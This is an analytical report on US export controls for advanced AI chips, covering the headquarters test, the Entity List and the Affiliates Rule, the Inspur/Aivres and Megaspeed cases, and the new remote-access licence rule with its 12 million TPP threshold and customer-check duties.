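A customer's billing address can also differ from the location of its headquarters. Nvidia reported revenue by customers' billing addresses until November 2025, when it switched to their headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports that the switch attributed another $7.9 billion of 2024 billings to customers with Chinese headquarters. These sales weren't necessarily unlawful. Nvidia warned that a customer's headquarters, the place of delivery and the final user can all be in different countries.

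The headquarters test is hard to apply when a company moves. Suppose a Chinese AI company creates a new parent in Singapore, exchanges its shares for shares in the new parent, and moves its chief executive there with a staff of ten. Its 500 engineers stay in Hangzhou. The headquarters is in Singapore if it is defined by where the chief executive works, but in China if it is defined by where most of the staff work. The May 2026 guidance requires exporters to identify the headquarters but doesn't explain which of these facts to use.

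BIS could write a more detailed definition, but a company can get around most single criteria. Directors can fly to Singapore for board meetings, and a company can rent a larger office. Moving hundreds of engineers is much more expensive, so staff location would be a better criterion for an AI developer. That criterion would work badly for a compute provider like Megaspeed, which can run billions of dollars' worth of chips with a small staff. BIS could also treat a company as Chinese for several years after it leaves China, but this would penalise founders who have really left.

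A sale creates a different problem because it can remove the Chinese parent. 7Road sold Megaspeed in March 2023, eight months before the headquarters test took effect. The parties therefore didn't need the sale to avoid the test, though they may have expected tighter rules. By the time of the large deliveries in 2024, Swiftdata was at the top of Megaspeed's ownership chain.

If Tan Yong Pong ran Swiftdata from Shanghai, BIS could argue that Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed could answer that Swiftdata's registration, address and declared owner were all Singaporean. The company register wouldn't settle the argument, because it doesn't record where directors make decisions.

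The test also applies only to companies. A Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and runs a Singapore company from there isn't an "ultimate parent company", so the citizen's nationality alone doesn't trigger it. CM Trade Law (2026) still advises sellers to analyse a buyer's ultimate beneficial ownership, which is sensible because the owner's name may lead to a Chinese parent that the buyer left out. The November 2026 rule includes a related duty to check who owns or controls a data centre's customers. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may now want exporters to consider control as well as ownership when they identify an ultimate parent.

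### The Entity List stops at the named company

The Entity List applies to fewer companies than the headquarters test, but usually to many more goods. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds companies by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. To add a company, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

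For most of its history, the list has not automatically covered a listed company's subsidiaries. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) describes the "legally distinct" standard behind this. The restrictions apply to a listed company's branch in the same country, even if it uses another name, because the branch is part of the company. They don't apply to a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person, unless BIS lists it too. This standard is in force in early December 2026.

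Inspur's history shows the weakness of that approach. The United States listed Inspur Group in March 2023, alleging that it had sought American technology for military supercomputers. A New York Times investigation, carried by The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*, found that within days Inspur had registered its main business at a building down the road from the listed address. American suppliers such as Intel had been selling to an Inspur subsidiary that the listing didn't name.

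The government took two years to deal with part of the problem. In March 2025 it added six Inspur subsidiaries to the list, including Inspur Taiwan and Inspur Software, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Aivres was not one of them.

Aivres used to be called Inspur Systems. IBTimes UK cites court filings that describe it as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, a Chinese company in the Inspur group. After the 2023 listing, the name on its Silicon Valley office changed from Inspur to Aivres. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia, more than $3 billion of it in computers with Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. Megaspeed was one of the recipients.

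*Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (ABS News Service, 2025), a reprint of an earlier New York Times article, reports legal experts' view that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it was based in California and recorded its sales as a US company. Although Aivres has a Chinese ultimate parent, the headquarters test doesn't restrict these purchases, because the test requires a licence only for destinations outside the United States and a sale from Nvidia to Aivres inside California isn't an export.

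The next step, from California to Malaysia, was an export. The buyer was Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary, so the headquarters test depended on whether Megaspeed was Chinese and for whom it was buying. Under the rules BIS was enforcing at the time, shipping to Malaysia did not in itself require a licence. On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American groups. A shipment like those from Aivres to Speedmatrix would now need a licence because of its destination, whoever owned the seller.

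Aivres could still have broken the law if it bought chips on behalf of its listed parent. The trade records don't show that it did or prove any illegal transfer to China. Neither Inspur nor Aivres answered The New York Times' questions. Federal officials have started looking into Aivres, but the status of their inquiry isn't public. Nvidia said it sells to well-known partners who work with it to follow the rules.

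Like Aivres, RiCloud AI is a Chinese-owned buyer of Nvidia chips in California, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*. Its owner, Yuxing InfoTech, has its headquarters in Shenzhen. Nvidia made RiCloud a partner about ten weeks after RiCloud was incorporated. The report that drew attention to RiCloud and Yuxing contains no accusation of wrongdoing against either company, according to UKNIP's *Nvidia chip sales to Chinese-owned firms under scrutiny*, but Senators John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester have urged the Commerce Department to tighten the rules for sales to such companies.

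### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS replaced the "legally distinct" standard with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically subjects a foreign company to the same restrictions as the listed parties that own 50% or more of it. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which has long applied a similar test to financial sanctions. The rule is now suspended, but it remains the main American attempt to apply the Entity List to subsidiaries.

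The rule adds listed parties' stakes together, so it covers a company if one listed party owns 30% and another owns 20%. National Law Review (2026) gives this example, and BIS gives a similar one with 35% and 15%. The owners don't need to act together. If they face different restrictions, the company gets the stricter set, even if it comes from the smaller shareholder. Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* points out that this makes the rule stricter than OFAC's, which generally adds together only stakes held by owners under the same type of sanctions.

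The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed party, L, owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. The rule covers A because L owns half of it, and then covers B because A owns half of B. L has a claim on only 25% of B's profits (0.50 × 0.50), but the rule doesn't multiply stakes along the chain. Starting at the top, it covers each company in which listed or already covered owners together hold at least 50%.

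| Structure | L's share of B's profits | Does the rule cover B? |
|---|---|---|
| L owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| L owns 50% of A, A owns 30% of B, and L owns another 20% of B directly | 35% | Yes |
| L owns 49% of A, and A owns 100% of B | 49% | No |
| L owns 100% of A, and A owns 49% of B | 49% | No |

The examples assume that nobody else in the structure is on a list. If L were at the top of a chain with four companies below it, each half-owned by the one above, the rule would cover the last company even though L had a claim on only about 6% of its profits. A listed party can remove the whole chain below it from the rule's coverage by selling one share of a 50% holding.

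Control alone does not bring a provider under the rule. If a listed company appoints every director of a provider but owns only 40% of its shares, the rule does not apply. BIS does, however, treat a large minority stake, shared directors or other signs of control as a red flag that obliges the seller to investigate further. The committee can also list the provider by name.

BIS's Red Flag 29 covers sellers who know that a listed party owns part of a customer but not how much. Before shipping, they must find out the percentage, get a licence or identify an exception. A licence application must name the listed owner and explain how the sellers tried to find the percentage and why they couldn't. If BIS establishes that the stake is below 50%, it returns the application because the seller doesn't need a licence.

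BIS applies strict liability, so it can penalise a seller for an unauthorised shipment even if the seller believed the customer was independent. What the seller knew affects the size of the penalty.

### What would the Affiliates Rule change for Inspur?

The rule would not cover Aivres. It applies only to foreign companies, so it excludes a US company even if listed parties own all of it. This limit follows from the purpose of export controls, which apply when goods leave the country, but it means the rule does not cover the part of Inspur's network that supplied Megaspeed.

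| Test | Aivres buys chips in California | An Inspur subsidiary in Singapore buys chips | Megaspeed bought chips in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test | No licence, because nothing leaves the US | Licence needed, because the ultimate parent is in China | Licence needed only if Megaspeed or its parent had a Chinese headquarters, or the chips were for a Chinese company |
| Entity List alone | No licence, because Aivres isn't on the list | Licence needed only if BIS has named the subsidiary, or it is buying for a listed company | No licence on the basis of its own name, because BIS listed it only in 2026 |
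| Affiliates Rule, if in force | No licence, because Aivres is a US company | Licence needed if listed parties own 50% or more | No licence, because no listed party is known to have owned half of it |

The headquarters test already requires a licence for advanced chips going to the Singapore subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule would extend the licence requirement to the many other goods that a listing covers, such as less powerful processors. For AI chips alone, the rule would matter more for listed companies based outside China and other D:5 countries, because the headquarters test doesn't cover their subsidiaries.

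The New York Times investigation linked Maginfra, a Chinese company, to Inspur. Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, including over 1,500 with prices typical of advanced AI machines, though the records don't identify the chips. Its office is down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors on its patents worked for Inspur. Maginfra's owner on paper is a government, not Inspur. Shandong province owns most of Inspur.

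The Affiliates Rule extends a listed company's restrictions to the companies it owns, but not to its owner or to other companies with the same owner. Two state-owned companies could therefore cooperate closely without either falling under the other's restrictions. Even if Maginfra's links to Inspur are as strong as the reporting suggests, BIS would have to list Maginfra by name to restrict it. In 2026 the administration instead gave Maginfra a licence to receive Nvidia's less powerful H200 chips.

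The rule would be more useful for the Megaspeed group. It would automatically extend the restrictions to Megaspeed's unlisted Australian subsidiary for as long as Megaspeed owned half of it, and an error in the name or country of another subsidiary would matter less. The rule would still not cover Megaspeed's US subsidiary if that subsidiary is an American company. Apex's listing would not affect its parent, Alibaba.

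### Suspended as part of a trade truce

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. China announced new export controls on rare earth minerals in October 2025, and on 30 October it agreed a truce with the United States in Busan, South Korea. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare earth controls.

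BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 and scheduled its return a year later. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last two more months. On 9 November, the day before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension to match the truce.

The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, after which the rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS did not change the rule itself and has not yet considered public comments on it. The two governments could also extend the truce, and National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool whether or not it takes effect in January.

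OFAC's own 50% rule still applies, because it is part of the Treasury's sanctions, not the suspended regulation. It covers companies owned by people and firms under those sanctions, and a company can be on the Entity List without being under Treasury sanctions.

### Does the Megaspeed listing need Footnote 4?

The Footnote 4 designation, which BIS left off the Megaspeed listing, triggers one of the buyer-based versions of the foreign direct product rule. This brings a much wider range of foreign-made goods under the EAR when the designated company is involved. BIS has used it for companies connected with advanced computing, including Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology in September 2025. Federal Register (2025) describes both as involved in producing chips for high-performance computing.

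As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the advanced computing version of the rule already brings a Taiwanese-made chip under the EAR, and BIS kept that version in its November 2026 changes. McGuire's argument that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's chip purchases holds only if Footnote 4 is the only way to bring such a chip under the EAR.

| Goods for Megaspeed | Under the EAR without Footnote 4? |
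|---|---|
| A Blackwell server shipped from California | Yes, because it leaves the United States |
| A Blackwell server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia | Yes, under the advanced computing version of the rule |
| A less powerful AI chip or a network chip, made and sold in Asia | Possibly not |

McGuire also pointed out that exports to Malaysia and four other countries had already needed licences since 19 November. The listing is stricter, because BIS presumes that it will refuse an application to supply Megaspeed, whereas it reviews applications under the country rule case by case. The listing also applies if Megaspeed has chips delivered outside those five countries.

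The omission of Footnote 4 matters more for the third row of the table. Thousands of AI chips need fast network equipment to work together, and Alice Huang's company in Hong Kong supplied such equipment to Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Without the footnote, some foreign-made network equipment may fall outside the EAR, so Megaspeed could keep expanding or repairing the systems around the chips it already has. BIS hasn't said whether it left the footnote out deliberately, and McGuire thought it might have been an oversight.

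### The case against ownership tests

Before the Affiliates Rule, exporters screened a customer by comparing its name with a list. BIS acknowledged that its combined screening list would no longer be complete under the rule. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) estimates that the rule raised the number of restricted companies from just over 3,000 named ones, plus those under certain sanctions, to "well into the tens of thousands". Nobody publishes a full list of these companies, so a distributor with thousands of customers has to investigate many harmless ones to find a few that the rule covers.

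BIS replied that exporters should already be doing this work for OFAC's rule, and that commercial databases can help. It expected little effect on its own workload, estimating that suspending its own rule for a year would save 245 licence applications. But that figure leaves out most of the cost, because companies spend money checking customers and may drop a doubtful one without applying for a licence. The reply is also less convincing for a small server dealer, which may have had little reason to trace ownership in China before.

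A seller may be unable to get some of the required information. Suppose a listed company secretly owns 60% of a Singapore provider through a nominee. The seller checks the public register, sees only the nominee and ships the goods. It has no red flag to resolve, because it doesn't know that a listed company has a stake. Under strict liability it could still face a penalty, even though the authorities closed the register that might have named the true owner.

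Supporters can argue that strict liability is useful because a seller who might be penalised will ask for ownership charts and contractual promises, and may refuse a customer who won't supply them. This pressure works better on a seller with other customers than on one whose largest buyer is the suspect company. Strict liability also disadvantages honest buyers in places where proof of ownership is hard to get.

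Any test based on share ownership misses control by contract, which is a harder objection to answer. BIS asked for comments on a lower threshold, which would cover more minority owners but also raise the cost of checking. A lower threshold would not help with a company like Apex, which has no known shares in Megaspeed. The headquarters test works better here if BIS can apply it to whoever the chips are for, but officials would then have to examine contracts.

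Other governments can also retaliate. Teter lists retaliatory export controls, harm to the US economy and lost credibility among the costs of extending American rules abroad. The United States needed rare earths from China enough to give up the Affiliates Rule temporarily in exchange for them. That exchange doesn't prove that the rule caused China's controls, because the two governments were already in a wider trade dispute.

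Naming companies one at a time also strains diplomatic relations. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Megaspeed group's companies were the first added to the Entity List since October 2025, and that the United States had held off adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chip maker CXMT. Officials told The New York Times that the Commerce Department had lost interest in pursuing cases involving China or Nvidia. A White House official said the administration had the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

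An ownership rule would spare officials from deciding on each subsidiary separately, but it would restrict thousands of companies at once, including some in allied countries. The whole rule is also easy to give up in a negotiation. Exporters can't tell from one truce to the next whether they will need the new checks, although a former BIS official quoted by National Law Review said major companies were already rewriting their contracts to prepare for 10 January.

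## What changes when a restricted company rents computing power?

The headquarters test and the Entity List restrict who can receive chips. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a Blackwell server could still rent one in Malaysia and use it from Hangzhou, and the server's owner didn't have to be Chinese. Alibaba reportedly used Megaspeed's chips this way.

### Why renting escaped the export rules

US export law covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. When someone rents a chip in another country, instructions and results cross the border but the chip does not. Cloud companies have operated for nearly twenty years on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export, according to *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

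BIS's 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters didn't expressly mention rentals. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The projection is hard to check because providers rarely publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies.

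Renting also makes ownership checks harder. A supplier can check a buyer's owners once, before shipping, but the buyer's own customers may change every month. What the supplier learns about those customers can be out of date before the servers are running.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) called cloud access a gap in the export controls but opposed closing it with a blanket ban, which a bill in Congress had proposed that July. Egan and Heim feared that American cloud companies would lose market share under a ban while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. They also saw an advantage in renting, because a provider can cut off a customer at any moment and already knows how much computing power each one uses, whereas the United States can't recall an exported chip.

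Under the proposal, American providers would report large customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Checks would apply above a set total number of operations, which providers can estimate from the chip-hours they bill. The government could then forbid large-scale service to companies on the Entity List without restricting smaller users.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required identity checks before a foreign customer could open an account, and it did not limit them to the largest users. It defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. If Ms A holds all the shares of a customer for Mr B, she meets the first test and he meets the second, so the provider would have had to look for both.

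The provider would also have collected the customer's address, country of incorporation, source of payment, and the internet addresses from which it managed the account. It would have checked the identities using documents or other evidence. It would also have needed a written policy on when to refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify, and would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. The standard was a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity, so a provider that was deceived by a good forgery might still have complied.

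The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) said the department might update the proposal before the end of 2024. The proposal was still not final in March 2025, and by then President Trump had revoked one of the two orders it was meant to carry out. BIS later introduced customer checks through export controls instead, which also cover foreign data centres.

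BIS took a small step in that direction in January 2026, when it began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the Chinese recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. The exporter must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

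### Section 744.24 and the 12 million TPP threshold

BIS released the rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies during the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027. According to BIS (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had taken opposing positions on China's access to advanced chips.

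The central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted for this purpose if the headquarters test covers it. BIS reviews applications case by case, and its usual licence exceptions don't apply.

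BIS can control a rental service this way without declaring the service an export, because the requirement applies to the chips. The requirement doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, where no export takes place, so this section doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting an American chip in Texas.

TPP stands for total processing performance. For a single chip it is twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

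2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 H100s fall just short of the threshold and 758 exceed it. National Law Review made the same calculation for newer hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
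| GB300 rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Megaspeed's imports were far above this threshold. If half of the roughly 136,000 chips in the customs data performed like B200s, those chips alone would total more than 200 times the threshold.

The threshold is also low compared with earlier American rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take 758 H100s about two years of running continuously at full 8-bit speed. Section 744.24 therefore covers many customers who are not training the largest models.

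As worded, the section counts how much computing power restricted companies can use, regardless of how long they can use it. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week takes the data centre over the threshold, but one that rents 700 for five years doesn't. The wording also suggests that the computing power available to all of a data centre's restricted customers is added together, in which case three Chinese companies with 300 H100s each would exceed the threshold.

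### How the new section fits with the older one

Section 744.24 applies alongside BIS's reading of the 2023 headquarters test, under which chips are "for" a Chinese company if it uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The new section depends on the amount of computing power rather than the share. The table shows how both rules apply to foreign data centres that use H100s and have a single Chinese customer each.

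| Data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | New section | Older rule, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 800 (12.7 million TPP, 8%) | Licence needed | No licence |
| 500 chips | 500 (7.9 million TPP, 100%) | No licence | Licence needed |
| 10,000 chips | 700 (11.1 million TPP, 7%) | No licence | No licence |

The second row poses a problem for small providers. A start-up with 500 chips and one Chinese customer is far below the new threshold, but its supplier would need a licence if BIS is right about the older rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

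### Linked sites, middlemen and later changes of use

A provider can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work as a single system, even if their only link is digital. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would treat those sites as linked, and whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted customers. Real separation could keep a site below the threshold, so inspectors may have to check network settings as well as addresses.

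Section 744.24 also covers computing power that reaches a restricted company through somebody else. Suppose the 4,000 chips Tern rents to the Turkish developer are H100s, with a combined TPP of about 63 million. While the developer works for itself and has no restricted owner, the section doesn't require a licence. If the developer starts training a model for a company in Beijing, it is using the same chips on behalf of a restricted company.

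Holland & Knight reports that BIS also includes a customer "providing" models to such a company. Read literally, this could cover a European developer that trains a model for its own purposes and sells a copy to a Chinese firm. BIS may not intend to cover such sales, but a compute provider cannot easily find out who will eventually buy its customers' models.

The duties continue after the sale. Under the export regulations, a change in how someone uses an item can count as a transfer within a country, even if no chip moves. National Law Review (2026) explains that a foreign data centre that later starts providing restricted access needs BIS's authorisation, even if the original sale was lawful and needed no licence. The supplier must warn its buyer about this at the time of sale.

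Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't avoid the restriction either. US export rules normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain a small share of American content, but sellers can't use that exemption if they know that someone in the supply chain will put the chips to the restricted use.

### Checks on the customers' owners

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, which under the export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks should establish whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

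The checks cover more than the licence requirement does. A data centre should record a Singaporean start-up's 5% Chinese shareholder, even if the start-up's rental doesn't count towards the threshold because its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore. The data centre should also record an individual owner who lives in Shanghai, although an individual can't be an ultimate parent company. BIS wants this information because a Chinese group might otherwise avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off the company that rents the computing power.

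Lawyers disagree about which customers are restricted. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats Chinese ownership or control as enough to make a company a restricted customer, while most other law firms consider only where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) tells companies to scrutinise "any" ownership or control. The 2024 proposal included a 25% minimum for these checks, but the law firms' summaries mention no minimum, so a careful data centre operator may have to ask about every shareholder.

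If a data centre provider refuses to answer a supplier's questions, the refusal is a red flag, and the supplier must presume that it has the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. The same applies if the provider is "unable" to give enough information, even if it honestly doesn't know the answers. Providers therefore have a reason to collect ownership details before a supplier asks for them.

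### Existing services and the recommender exemption

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Applying by then isn't enough. A data centre that continues without a licence could "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define a significant volume, but anything above 12 million TPP probably counts, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

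Chinese AI companies were trying to secure computing capacity overseas before there was any rule, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Signing early won't protect a large contract for long, because the provider needs a licence to keep fulfilling it.

Applying is also risky for a provider that rents most of its capacity to a Chinese company, because it has to tell BIS so in its application. BIS regards the shipments behind such an arrangement as violations going back to 2023 and has advised the companies involved to disclose them voluntarily. Some providers may prefer to end the contract quietly instead of applying. BIS would then learn less about past rentals than it might have if it had promised not to penalise applicants.

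The licence requirement doesn't apply to computing power that a restricted company uses exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed. The definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could therefore use exempt chips to choose which videos people see, but couldn't also run a chatbot on them. Whoever relies on the exemption must file a report with BIS.

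Both jobs can run on the same hardware, so an inspector can't verify the exemption by looking at the servers. The provider would need to know what software the customer runs, and providers that rent out whole machines for months usually don't know.

### Licences for five countries

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. The Tech Portal notes that an earlier report listed Norway and South Africa, but the published rule doesn't include them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

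BIS decides each application on its effect on US security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. A provider with excellent compliance could therefore have a weaker application because its government is slow to answer BIS's requests.

An exporter needs no country licence if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter files monthly reports. The reports must list the parties to each transaction and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are due on the first business day of the following month, so reports on the first exempt shipments were due on 1 December 2026.

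The exemption removes only the country licence. If Microsoft used a data centre in Malaysia to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, section 744.24 would apply to it just as it would to a Malaysian provider.

Under this wording, a headquarters in the United States is enough, so a company like Aivres, the California server dealer with a Chinese ultimate parent, might qualify for the exemption if it opened its own data centre in Malaysia. The older headquarters test would still require a licence because the parent is in China. A supplier that checked only the new rule could miss that requirement.

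The monthly reports give BIS a record of ultimate parents, but only for deals that involve American groups. For other buyers in the five countries, BIS has their licence applications. A shipment to a provider in Norway may produce neither a report nor an application, and the supplier may keep its customer checks on file until BIS asks for them.

### What can a data centre verify about an offshore customer?

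Suppose Heron Labs Ltd, an invented company registered in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), wants to rent 900 H100s from a cloud provider in Malaysia. That is about 14 million TPP, so the provider needs to know whether Heron is a restricted company. The provider can get the public BVI extract and require an ownership chart and passports. The chart shows one shareholder, Ms A, a Singaporean who lives in Singapore.

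The provider can call Ms A and check that her passport is genuine, but it usually can't compare the chart with the BVI's closed ownership records. If Ms A holds the shares on behalf of a company in Shenzhen, the papers could look the same. Nvidia, or whichever dealer sold the provider its servers, sees only the provider's file on Heron.

The provider has evidence that a company registrar lacks, because it deals with Heron every day. A Shenzhen company might pay the invoices. Heron's engineers might log in from Shenzhen, or use a Chinese group's email address to ask for support. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to collect most of this information. None of this is proof, since a Singaporean start-up can employ engineers in Shenzhen, but it gives the provider a reason to ask for contracts and bank records.

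A careful customer can hide these signs by paying through a Singapore bank account and routing its connections through a server in another country. Disguising a large business for years is harder, because somebody has to fund Heron's rent. A start-up with no products and no known investors that can pay for 900 H100s ought to attract questions even if its identity documents are in order.

Indirect access is even harder to check. A cloud company's logs may show that Heron is training a large model, but not who commissioned it. The cloud company can require Heron to promise in the contract that it has no restricted clients, and can reserve the right to inspect Heron's accounts. Beyond that, the cloud company depends largely on Heron's honesty.

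### Splitting an order among several customers

A Chinese developer that wants 3,000 H100s, or about 47 million TPP, without a licence could split the order into five rentals of 600 chips, each with 9.5 million TPP. The chance of detection depends on how it splits the order.

If the developer rents openly through five subsidiaries at one data centre, the split achieves nothing, because the restricted customers count together. If it uses five unconnected data centres instead, still renting openly, each stays below 12 million TPP and may need no licence under section 744.24, provided the developer doesn't use most of any one site. This looks like a limited gap in the rule, because training a single large model takes fast connections between the chips, and connecting the sites could make them linked data centres. The developer could still run separate copies of a finished model at the five sites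 without connecting them.

The developer could also set up five companies with nominee owners in different countries and have them all rent computing power in one data centre. On paper, the companies would have no connection to one another or to China. But if they are training a model together, the provider's network will carry heavy traffic between them. The provider might also notice that the accounts opened in the same week, run the same software, or have the same payer or administrator.

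A cloud company that runs the network can look for these patterns automatically, much as a bank looks for linked accounts. No one has published a test of how well this works on AI customers. Innocent companies can also share an accountant, a software supplier or an investor. The five companies could avoid the most obvious sign by running separate copies of a model and never exchanging data.

Detection is hardest when the five nominee companies use five different providers, because each provider sees one ordinary customer with 600 chips. Egan and Heim wanted providers to work together against such evasion and asked the government to explain how competitors could share customer information without breaking antitrust law. BIS could instead compare the data centres' customer checks itself, since suppliers must be able to produce them on request. It would have to ask several suppliers and match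 names, payers and addresses. The rule doesn't set up a shared customer database to do this routinely.

### What colocation landlords can't see

The rule refers to "data centres", but at a colocation site that term might describe at least two companies, the landlord and the tenant. The AI Diffusion Rule was more explicit. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that that rule's approval scheme for data centres allowed for different companies to own the building, guard it, own the servers, secure the software and use the computing power.

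Under section 744.24, the supplier should generally get its answers from the tenant, which buys the chips, signs up the customers and would be the one to change how the chips are used. A landlord such as YTL Power probably couldn't answer a questionnaire about the tenant's customers, given how it describes its own role.

If the landlord leaves an answer blank, that shouldn't matter as long as the tenant has good records. But if the tenant is a small offshore company that also discloses little, the supplier has nobody else to ask and must presume that it needs a licence. Landlords may respond by writing leases that require tenants to provide customer lists. Tenants may resist, because some colocation companies also sell cloud services and could use the lists to approach the tenants' customers.

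A landlord can judge a tenant's size from its electricity use, but not whether its customers are in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to exceed the new threshold of 12 million TPP require around 1 megawatt, not counting cooling. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A tenant could therefore be well over the new threshold in a data centre too small to attract attention under the old guidance.

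### Objections from companies and governments

Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. Egan and Heim had made a similar point about a blanket ban. Chinese companies that rent American chips depend on American hardware and software, and losing access gives them a stronger reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. Latiff and Kok's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump* quotes the analyst Neil Shah, who predicts a "severe short-term compute bottleneck" for Chinese technology companies but calls the rule a long-term catalyst for separation. Investors apparently expected both effects, since Alibaba's shares fell 5% the day after the announcement and those of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, rose 7%.

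Supporters can reply that the controls are meant to create a bottleneck. If rented chips supply about a quarter of China's AI computing power, Chinese factories will struggle to replace them quickly. The rule is also milder than the ban that Egan and Heim opposed, because it does not restrict small rentals and it allows licences. How much milder it is depends on how many licences BIS grants, and no decisions under the rule are public yet.

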